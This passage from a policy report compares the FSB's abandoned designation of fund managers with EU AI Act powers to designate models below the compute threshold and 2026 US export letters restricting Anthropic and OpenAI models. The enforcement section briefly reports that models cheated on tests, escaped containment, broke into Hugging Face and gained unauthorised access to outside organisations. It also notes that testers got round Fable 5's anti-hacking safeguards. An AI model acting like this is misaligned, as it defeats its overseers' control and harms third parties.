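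The designation plan would probably have missed the pooled funds. A traditional fund with heavy borrowing needed at least $30 billion in net assets to meet the 2015 threshold, and the pooled funds were probably all smaller. The plan would also have exempted the pension schemes themselves.

The proposed test for managers looks more useful. Three firms, BlackRock, Legal & General's investment arm and Insight Investment, ran most of the LDI market, and the first two each managed more than $1 trillion. A supervisor looking at all of either firm's business could have seen that many small funds and separate accounts had made the same leveraged bet. This is probably the best evidence since 2015 for examining managers as whole firms.

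But several things weaken it. Insight belonged to BNY Mellon, a designated bank under group-wide supervision, yet its clients faced the same demands for cash. American officials would have led the assessment of BlackRock, and they might not have spent much time on British pensions. The Bank of England already knew about the risk, having studied LDI leverage in 2018, but it had no direct power over pension schemes or over pooled funds based mostly in Ireland and Luxembourg.

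After the crisis, regulators set the missing minimum for the rise in yields that LDI funds must be able to absorb. In 2023 Britain's Pensions Regulator told schemes to use LDI arrangements that could absorb a rise of at least 2.5 percentage points, plus a margin for everyday movements. To meet that standard, the fund in the example would have to cut its gilts to £200 million and its borrowing from £200 million to £100 million. In 2024 Ireland and Luxembourg set a minimum of three percentage points for the sterling LDI funds based there. Regulators applied these standards to every fund of that kind, whereas designating two managers would not have covered them all.

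### How much became law

The FSB made further recommendations on leverage in the non-bank sector in July 2025. It advised governments to choose from measures on activities, such as minimum collateral for loans, and measures on entities, such as leverage limits for a type of fund. "Entity-based" meant something different here than in the designation plan, because a limit on all property funds, such as Ireland's 2022 limit, does not single out any firm.

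The table shows what became of the main rules.

| Rule | Outcome |
|---|---|
| US liquidity rule for mutual funds (2016) | In force, but the SEC dropped public summaries of each fund's liquidity in 2018 |
| US plans for keeping managers running and transferring clients (proposed 2016) | The SEC never adopted them |
| US limit on funds' derivatives (proposed 2015) | The SEC adopted it in 2020, with a more flexible limit |
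| US money market fund rules (2023) | In force, with a fee in place of swing pricing |
| Compulsory swing pricing for US mutual funds (proposed 2022) | The SEC did not adopt it |
| EU requirement that open-ended funds choose at least two tools for managing withdrawals | In force since April 2026 |
| Minimum buffers for British LDI funds | In force since 2023 in Britain and 2024 in Ireland and Luxembourg |

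The FSB is not very satisfied with the results, and warned in July 2024 that many of the weaknesses behind recent episodes of stress were "still largely in place". The 2025 review led by Randal Quarles, a former Federal Reserve official, found a "concerning trend of delayed or stalled implementation" across the G20's reforms. The FSB listed liquidity mismatch in money market and open-ended funds among the main gaps, along with the collection of data on securities lending and similar deals. IOSCO had agreed to revisit its policies on money market funds, but the FSB's July 2025 work plan still listed the deadline as "TBD", more than five years after the run.

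### The case for keeping designation

*Regulating Entities and Activities* (2019), by the legal scholars Jeremy Kress, Patricia McCoy and Daniel Schwarcz, makes the fullest argument against relying on activity rules alone. It contends that governments have wrongly treated designation and activity rules as substitutes when they need both. To write an activity rule, regulators must work out in advance which practices are dangerous. They will miss some, so they also need the power to supervise a whole firm whose collapse would do serious damage.

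Their argument fits the insurer AIG well. Before 2008 AIG sold protection against losses on mortgage securities. It also lent out its own securities and invested the cash it received in mortgages. Few regulators saw either business as a threat to the financial system, and still fewer looked at the two together. The US government committed about $182 billion to the rescue. A supervisor responsible for the whole group would have been more likely to notice that both businesses depended on the same housing market.

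Lack of foresight was less of a problem in the two fund crises. Regulators had worried about runs on funds for years before March 2020, and the Bank of England had examined LDI four years before the LDI crisis. They understood much of the danger but did not make adequate rules in time.

The same scholars also point out that no single authority in the United States can regulate an activity wherever it takes place, an argument that fits this record better. Congress created FSOC partly because some observers thought gaps and silos between regulators had hampered them before 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025). But designation is one of the few steps FSOC can take itself. When it finds a dangerous activity, it can usually only recommend that the responsible regulators act, and they may refuse or lack the power.

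Designation also requires officials to know in advance which firm to name. Archegos, one trader's private investment firm, collapsed in March 2021 and cost its banks more than $10 billion. Its exposure peaked at about $160 billion, on $36 billion of capital, well below the FSB's $400 billion threshold for private funds. It had taken its positions through several banks, none of which saw its total exposure. Better data, or higher collateral requirements for this kind of trade, would have been more useful than a list of large firms.

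The industry argues that activity rules should come first because they treat competitors alike and reduce the incentive to move risky business elsewhere. For funds, the events of 2020 and 2022 mostly support this. But the argument is about which tool to use first, and it does not justify making designation so difficult that regulators can never use it. The LDI buffers and the changes to money market funds came only after central banks had stepped in, and regulators who cannot fall back on designation may find it harder to get such rules adopted before a crisis.

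### FSOC changes its guidance again

FSOC has changed its position on this question with each change of administration. It set out its designation procedure in April 2012 and added to it in February 2015, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2023). Its December 2019 guidance, issued under President Trump, put activities first. FSOC would designate a firm only if an activities-based approach could not adequately address the risk and the expected benefits justified the costs, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Proposed FSOC Changes to Nonbank SIFI Designation Guidance* explains. The cost test addressed one of the court's criticisms in the MetLife case. FSOC also agreed to assess how likely a firm was to fall into financial distress.

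Under President Biden, FSOC removed these hurdles in November 2023 but designated no companies. After Trump returned to office, the SEC's new chair, Paul Atkins, called non-bank designation "misguided from the start" and a potential weapon for punishing companies, in remarks published in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Chair Speaks on Potential Revisions to FSOC’s Non-Bank Designation Guidance* (2025). On 25 March 2026, FSOC proposed restoring most of the 2019 approach. The proposal, *Authority To Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies*, would also replace the separate framework FSOC uses to analyse risks. In its briefing *Back to the Future* (2026), the law firm Debevoise expected the path to designation to become longer and narrower.

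The council voted unanimously to publish the proposal, according to ICI's *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026). ICI, the fund industry's trade body, welcomed the proposal and also asked the Senate to pass the FSOC Improvement Act, which would require the council to consider other remedies before designating a firm. Future councils could not undo that law as easily as past councils have undone one another's guidance.

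Americans for Financial Reform, Public Citizen and the Sierra Club opposed the change in a joint letter, Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC*. They argued that the change would make it harder to designate firms that endanger the financial system. Americans for Financial Reform's *FSOC’s Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Designations* (2026) mentioned insurers, non-bank mortgage lenders, and private equity and credit firms. These examples support the critics' case better than mutual funds would, because American insurers and many mortgage lenders answer mainly to state regulators, so it is less clear who would write and enforce a national rule on their activities.

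FSOC had not finalised the guidance by the autumn. On 15 July it discussed the public comments and agreed to keep working towards a final version, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). At its next meeting, on 29 September, it approved a budget and minutes but announced no decision on the guidance, according to *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring* (2026).

The practical effect may be small for now. American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* noted that FSOC had not designated a firm in more than a decade, even when its guidance made designation easier. But the tougher procedure could matter in an emergency, when the council would have to show that slower remedies were not enough before acting.

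### Insurers kept more of the entity-based approach

Insurance regulators also moved away from a public list, but they gave up less of their original approach. In November 2019 the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, which sets global standards for the industry, adopted its "holistic framework". Under it, national supervisors are expected to watch for the build-up of risk across the sector and apply tougher requirements, such as plans for a shortage of cash, to the insurers that need them. The FSB stopped designating insurers three years later.

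The association still collects detailed data every year on about 60 large insurers and scores them on indicators similar to those behind the old list. Supervisors discuss the results together. The FSB can also still say publicly that a particular insurer is systemically important. So regulators can still identify a dangerous firm and compare it with others without an annual list of names.

IOSCO has built nothing similar for funds. The 2017 recommendations asked it to collect totals for countries and regions, which can show that leverage is rising but not which funds are responsible. National regulators may know more about the funds they supervise, but the FSB and IOSCO abandoned the plan under which they would have assessed individual funds and managers together.

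## The EU's power to designate AI models below its compute threshold

The FSB and IOSCO never finished their plan for designating funds, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, already has a similar power over AI models. The EU's AI Act puts general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, in a special category if they pose "systemic risk". Models usually enter this category because their training compute exceeds a threshold, but the Commission can also add a model that used less. The company that develops the model and offers it in the EU must then follow extra rules or risk a fine. As of 6 December 2026, there was no public sign that the Commission had added any model this way.

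### A threshold that creates a presumption

Under *Article 51*, a model belongs in the category if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard rises as models improve. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

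The FSB's size thresholds only selected funds for examination, whereas the EU's threshold puts a model in the systemic-risk category by default. *Article 52* gives the provider two weeks to notify the European Commission after the model crosses the threshold, or after it becomes known that it will. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so the notice may be due before the model is finished. The provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the model stays in the category if the Commission finds the arguments unconvincing.

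A model below the threshold can also have high-impact capabilities, in which case its provider should notify the Commission. But Article 51 sets no benchmark score for deciding whether a model has such capabilities, so a provider can easily conclude that its model does not.

The Commission's discretion is meant for such cases. It can designate a model if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities. It can do this on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, a reasoned warning from the EU's scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act, as lawmakers adopted it in 2024, lists seven criteria:

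- the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a model
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy use
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- results on benchmarks and other tests, including how well it works autonomously, learns new tasks and uses tools
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use it
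- the number of registered end-users.

Like the FSB's indicators for funds, these criteria have no weights. The first three mostly measure what went into a model, so an unusually capable small model will look unimportant on all of them. To designate it, the Commission would have to rely mainly on test results or on how many people use the model.

### How the scientific panel can raise an alert

*Article 90*, in the European Commission's edition, lets the panel issue an alert if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for the systemic risk category. The alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons.

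The two grounds for an alert may not be equally useful. Article 52 mentions only alerts about a concrete risk as a basis for designation, while Article 51 refers to qualified alerts in general. A provider might therefore argue that an alert on the other ground cannot support a designation. That argument would probably fail, because the Commission can also designate a model without any alert, but it could complicate a court case.

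The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the panel's procedure. Members can start work on an alert on their own initiative, but a majority of the panel must vote to issue it. Members cannot work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and they must declare their interests publicly.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, then has two weeks to deal with the alert. It can close the alert, or it can request information from the provider, test the model or demand changes. Before taking any of these steps, it must inform the AI Board, which represents the EU's member states, but does not need the Board's approval.

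### What designation does to a provider

When a model is designated, its provider takes on extra duties for that model only. Under Article 55, the provider must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the systemic risks it poses. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and other attacks. These duties add to the paperwork that the Act requires for general-purpose models.

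In practice, a designation can reach well beyond one model. Providers can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the rules. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), providers must decide who owns each risk, who monitors it, who oversees that work and who checks that it is adequate. They must also give those people enough money, staff and computing power. A company that sets this up for one model is unlikely to ignore it for the rest.

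The nearest equivalent in the FSB's plan would be designating a fund and making its manager responsible. Designating a single model avoids labelling a whole company dangerous because of one product, but the designation does not automatically cover the company's next model. Commission guidelines from 2025 generally treat later versions built on the same large training run as one model. A model from a new run would need its own assessment.

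A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a discretionary designation after six months. The request must give detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission refuses, the provider must wait another six months to try again. Meanwhile, the model's name should appear on a list that Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and keep up to date.

The provider also normally has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision. The designation stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it at the provider's request. Such cases are slow. The Commission designated the online retailer Zalando as a very large platform under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, in April 2023, and the General Court rejected Zalando's challenge in September 2025. The ruling is mildly encouraging for the Commission, but Zalando's designation depended on a count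 of users. Judges may look more closely at a designation that depends on seven unweighted criteria. By the time they rule, the AI developer will probably have replaced the model in dispute.

### Why a compute threshold needs a backup

Regulators like compute as a measure because a developer can estimate it before anyone has tested the model. But better training methods let developers get the same capabilities with less compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using thresholds to find models that deserve a closer look, updating them as the technology changes, and combining them with other measures. The EU's discretionary power is one way to combine a compute threshold with other measures.

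Recent evidence from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suggests the problem is growing. In December 2026 its chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took considerably fewer. Some of the models below that figure had advanced the state of the art. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out that the figure includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and follow instructions.

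According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that much of the recent progress had come from better algorithms and that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOPs could miss capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, although it expects this to cover more of its own models.

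None of this shows that any Claude model was below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, which is a tenth of the figure Anthropic gave. A model trained with 8×10^25 operations would fit Anthropic's description and still be at eight times the EU's threshold. The disclosure is strong evidence against relying on 10^26, as California's law on frontier AI does, and weaker evidence against relying on 10^25.

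The compute needed to reach a given level of ability is falling. Suppose a certain level takes 3×10^25 operations in 2026, and the amount needed halves every year. It will take 1.5×10^25 in 2027 and 7.5×10^24 in 2028, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25, so a new model with that ability would no longer trigger the presumption.

By then the same model might no longer match the most advanced ones either, and so might lack "high impact capabilities" as the Act defines them. But a model that could help someone attack a hospital's computers in 2026 could probably still do so in 2028, unless defences have improved. Because the Act's standard rises as the leading models improve, it can miss dangers that depend on an absolute level of skill. The Commission could try to close this gap with the untested argument that the model's impact is equivalent even if its capabilities are not.

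A fixed threshold can also catch too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. The research group Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to either cope with many models or keep raising the threshold. The Commission can change the threshold through secondary legislation, which the European Parliament or the member states can block. Raising it would spare the AI Office much work on unremarkable models, but it would also leave a larger number of capable models below the threshold, and the Commission could cover those only by using its judgement to designate them.

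Another weakness of the threshold is that outsiders can rarely check a developer's compute figures. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complained in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify compute use and test results. This would also help the Commission designate models at its discretion, since it needs its own evidence about a model whose provider has not come forward.

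### Enforcement since August 2026

Lawmakers have delayed the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, but the Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission unit that evaluates models had only 36 people at the end of July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

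The scientific panel is also new. The European Commission appointed its 60 members, the most the rules allow, in June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. Most of them work in universities, according to the Commission. Their expertise includes testing models' capabilities and measuring compute, the two subjects a discretionary designation would depend on most.

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers with models in the systemic risk category got extra questions about their Article 55 duties. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, found the AI Office very cooperative before August, but says it then expected providers to have their documents ready.

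Two incidents that summer were the first real test of the designation power. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, while trying to cheat on a test, had escaped the test environment, reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, also during testing.

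In the Commission's public response on 11 September, its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

Both companies had voluntarily given documents to the AI Office. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the AI Office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The scientific panel contributed questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Commission asked about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result.

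The companies may have a good legal defence, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. The Commission might argue that the incidents reveal a failure to assess risk during internal research, but some lawyers doubt that the Act covers this. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

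This dispute is about what providers must do once their models are in the category, so it reveals little about how a contested designation would go. It does suggest that the process would be slow, because the Commission had not announced formal proceedings four months after its powers took effect, even with two widely reported incidents to investigate.

The Commission also seems to have made no discretionary designation, and its accounts of the panel's October and November meetings do not mention a qualified alert. The panel could have issued an alert without the public knowing, since its transparency rules do not specifically require it to publish alerts. A designation would be harder to miss because of the public list.

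### A capable model at half the threshold

An invented example shows how the power might work. A company trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common estimate of the compute is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training the model takes about 5×10^24 operations, half the EU's threshold. After the model's release, outside testers find that it is nearly as good as the leading models at breaking into computer systems. About 4,000 businesses in the EU have registered to use it.

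1. The provider does not notify the Commission. The presumption does not apply, and the provider concludes that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The first chance to redesign came even earlier, because a developer who expects to cross the threshold can plan a smaller training run.

2. Members of the panel gather evidence. They can use public tests, but to see internal documents they need the support of at least 20 of the 60 members, and the AI Office must agree that the request is necessary and proportionate. The provider can contest such a request by citing trade secrets, and can cause delay by giving incomplete answers.

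3. The panel votes, and at least 31 members must support the alert. The provider has no formal right of reply at this stage. It can still contest the evidence by publishing its own tests, or by speaking at a hearing if the panel holds one.

4. The AI Office decides whether to investigate. If the alert arrives complete on 1 March, the deadline is 15 March. If the office asks the panel for more evidence and gets it on 1 April, the deadline moves to 15 April. The provider can try to get the alert closed by redesigning the product, for example by blocking requests for help with hacking.

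5. The Commission investigates and applies Annex XIII. The provider can contest almost every criterion, since its compute is half the threshold, its business users are well below 10,000, and its test scores are slightly behind the leaders'. General EU law gives it a right to be heard before a decision that would harm it. It can cause further delay by promising new test results, or redesign again by replacing the model with one from a new training run.

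6. The Commission designates the model, and the extra duties begin. The provider can contest this in court, ask for a suspension, or wait six months and request a reassessment. It can also withdraw the model from the EU.

The provider has the most opportunity to delay designation at the fifth step. The two-week deadline covers only the AI Office's first response to the alert, and neither Article 51 nor Article 52 sets a deadline for the Commission's decision on designation. Because the unit has 36 people to evaluate models, it may be reluctant to spend months on one that its provider is about to replace. The Commission could save time by acting without an alert, but it would then have to defend its decision without the backing of most of the panel.

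Under the FSB's plan, a fund's home regulator would have written the assessment, and a single member could have blocked the result by objecting. An AI provider cannot avoid designation by persuading one government. But like the fund managers, it would hold much of the evidence and face a regulator that has no fixed formula for designation.

This provider would probably defend itself better by redesigning its model than by suing. A ruling from the General Court could take more than two years, while a new model might be ready within months. The provider could keep the new model's compute below the threshold too, and the Commission could designate it only after a separate assessment.

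## US government restrictions on particular AI models in 2026

The US government had no published procedure for designating AI models in June 2026, but it restricted the newest models of two companies within two weeks. The European Commission has such a procedure and seems not to have used it.

### A voluntary scheme

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it alarmed officials. President Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which created a category called "covered frontier model" for models whose hacking abilities pass a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified testing process, so a developer may have to ask the government whether its own model is covered.

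On paper, the label carries no duties. The order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The order also disclaimed any authority to create a compulsory licence. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the administration could not lawfully have created one anyway without an existing statute or a new one from Congress.

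Ten days later the Commerce Department found an existing statute.

### The letter to Anthropic

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and a more capable model, Mythos 5, to a limited group. Fable 5 had safeguards meant to stop people using it for hacking. According to the Fox Business article *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies testing the model found a way around the safeguards.

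At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either model. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*. Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

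The two sides disagree about what led to the restrictions. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the workaround gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" had caused the restrictions. A source close to Anthropic replied that officials had given no details in their first call and had only asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

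Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had seen the technique uncover only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any workaround. If that is right, restricting Fable 5 alone did little for security. But outsiders cannot judge because the government has not published its evidence.

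Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said the government had assessed the risks itself and had not acted on "a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). He credited the assessment to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre also within the Commerce Department.

Anthropic complied, objected in public and negotiated. It sent senior technical staff to Washington and held virtual meetings with officials every day. On 26 June Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, after Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Customers began to regain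 access to Fable 5 the next day.

### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI had been showing the government its next model, GPT-5.6, for about a month. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released the model to a small group of partners instead of the public. OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer or that the launch would be limited to around 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

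OpenAI complied with the request but wrote that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default". The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. No public order required OpenAI to comply, but it had just seen a competitor lose its two best models in one evening.

### An old power with a new use

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that this avoids the public notice and comment that a new regulation would normally need. The department had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Kessler testified that the letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

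Nobody had used the power on access to an AI model before, and the legal basis is shaky. Lutnick's letter relied on two provisions, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other concerns exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but the letter applied to every foreign national, including Canadians.

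It is also doubtful that using a model remotely counts as an export. The customer types a question and gets an answer, but the model stays on the company's servers. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department advised that remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the existing controls did not cover it.

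The government's best reply may be that access could give away some of the technology itself through distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument unconvincing. Export rules do not treat showing a foreigner the machine-readable version of a program as releasing its source code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from that version.

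These arguments might have won in court, but there was hardly time to make them. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, and the restrictions ended a week later. Congress has also exempted most decisions under the 2018 export control law from the statute normally used to challenge federal agencies. MetLife escaped designation partly because FSOC had ignored the cost to the company, and a firm fighting an export letter might not be able to make that argument.

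### Why the letter worked in hours

The FSB spent years on its method without naming a fund, then shelved it after IOSCO asked for a different approach. Lutnick could act with a single letter because he had legal authority, whereas the FSB needed a consensus among its members and then national governments willing to act on its list.

The two cases also differ in who gained from delay. BlackRock could carry on as before while the FSB deliberated, so each missed deadline benefited the industry. Each day Anthropic argued, its customers went without its best products, so it had a strong reason to settle even if it thought the letter unlawful. A regulator that can impose a restriction before discussing it does not need to win the argument quickly.

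The asset managers also had two drafts to criticise, and they spent more than a year doing so. The government had published no thresholds or indicators for Anthropic to criticise. Fund managers had also fought as a united industry, with the SEC on their side. In Anthropic's case, Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to put similar controls on competitors' models with comparable hacking abilities, and the warning about Fable 5 reportedly came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors.

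The comparison is a little unfair to the FSB, which was trying to build a permanent system for many firms in many countries. The Commerce Department restricted two products for 18 days, and it acted quickly partly because it skipped the work that had taken the FSB so long. It produced no method that another official could apply to the next model, and both this restriction and OpenAI's ended through private negotiation.

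### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The administration said it had finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline. It would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). The framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Some of the most capable open models are Chinese, and their developers were unlikely to volunteer for American testing.

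Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the text of the seven-page framework, dated 31 July, under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued for it. In September it narrowed its request to four kinds of record, including the framework, the names of the trusted partners and the legal authority for the scheme. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). To withhold the framework, officials cited exemptions for classified information, material that other laws protect, and privileged internal documents.

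Some of this secrecy is sensible, because a published hacking test would help developers train their models to score well or badly on it and might give attackers ideas. There seems to be less reason to keep secret who makes the decision, how long it can take or how a company can appeal. The FSB also planned to keep funds' data confidential but still published its procedure.

### Licensing without a statute

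Critics with quite different politics have concluded that the system amounts to de facto licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" on the day OpenAI announced its limited release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the longer case. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but warns that a president with secret criteria could hold back one company's model and approve a rival's, or give one political party early access before an election.

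The worry is plausible in Anthropic's case. The Defense Department had been fighting the company since February and was trying in court to label it a "supply chain risk". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. This does not prove that the government acted out of spite, and the security concern may have been real. But without published criteria, nobody can show that the government would have treated another company the same way.

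"Licensing" is accurate for Anthropic, because the letter required a licence, but in OpenAI's case the word describes a request backed by an implied threat. Kessler made the threat fairly plain in July, when he said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", a remark that does not fit a voluntary scheme. Still, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the August plan for a federal law from the advocacy group ARI, goes too far in saying that the administration is "regularly" preventing releases. The public record contains two cases, and both ended within weeks.

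ARI proposes a useful alternative in which Congress would let named officials halt a dangerous model immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Under that rule, the government would have had until 5:21 p.m. on Monday 15 June to ask a court to extend its letter of 12 June. To keep Fable 5 offline, it would have had to produce substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

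Anthropic also wants a formal process. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for this power in an essay days before the letter arrived.

### A FINRA for AI

Some companies and officials would prefer a new body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers. Brokers have to join and pay for it, and the SEC supervises it.

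In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body of this kind for AI. Days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, which Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing. Claims Journal reprinted the story as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The new regulator would answer to the SEC, and the finance and technology industries would help set its standards. 杨, who summarized the report in Chinese in *报道：美国考虑设立独立AI监管机构，对顶级AI模型进行安全审查*, wrote that it was unclear what tests the regulator would run or how much the SEC would do. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX, who rarely agree, all praised Hassabis's proposal.

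Little seems to have been said publicly about the plan since then. The White House said in July that it was weighing several options, and by early December it had not publicly adopted this one. A full version would need Congress to pass a law, because only a statute could make membership compulsory and the body's rules binding.

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) gives the most detailed design for a self-regulatory body. Thomas had suggested the idea in April. Any developer with a model trained with at least 10^26 operations would have to join. The supervisor would control that threshold, since existing members would be tempted to set it to suit themselves. Independent governors would outnumber industry ones, as they do at FINRA, where the split is 12 to 10. If the body failed to write an adequate rule by a deadline, the supervisor could write its own.

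This is still entity-based regulation, and Thomas would even allow case-by-case designation of developers that had plainly arranged their business to avoid the rules. Developers would in effect accept designation in return for a large say in what it involved, a bargain the FSB never offered the asset managers.

In 2014 and 2015 securities regulators took up the asset managers' arguments in their official capacity, partly because they wanted to keep other regulators out of the industry. If the plan gave the SEC authority over AI developers, the agency would have a similar reason to resist the Commerce Department and the NSA. Its chair, Paul Atkins, already dislikes designation in finance.

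The SEC would probably be a weaker ally this time. Its objections carried weight because it understood funds better than the central bankers did. Thomas points out that it lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help someone build a cyberweapon. He also notes that the president can now remove the leaders of independent agencies at will, so an SEC chair who publicly opposed the White House might soon be fired. The SEC also has no vote on export control letters, as opposed to the vote it had on FSOC.

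Thomas would rather build the supervisor out of CAISI and leave it in the Commerce Department. That would solve much of the expertise problem, but the same Cabinet secretary would oversee both the supervisor and the officials who send the letters, which would make a public split like the one between IOSCO and the FSB less likely.

The industry body might come closer to repeating the securities regulators' role. It would employ many of the people who understood the models best, and the president could not dismiss its board. If it had tested and approved a model, a Commerce Secretary who wanted to restrict that model would have to explain why the experts were wrong. This could protect companies from arbitrary restrictions or a dangerous model from a justified one, depending on how independent the board was. In an article for the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, Steele (2026) uses the record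 in finance to argue that such bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

Creating the body would not take away the Commerce Department's power to send another letter, either. Unless Congress also limited that power, a developer could follow every rule its industry had written and still suddenly lose its best model.

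## AI developers' campaigns against rules aimed at developers and models

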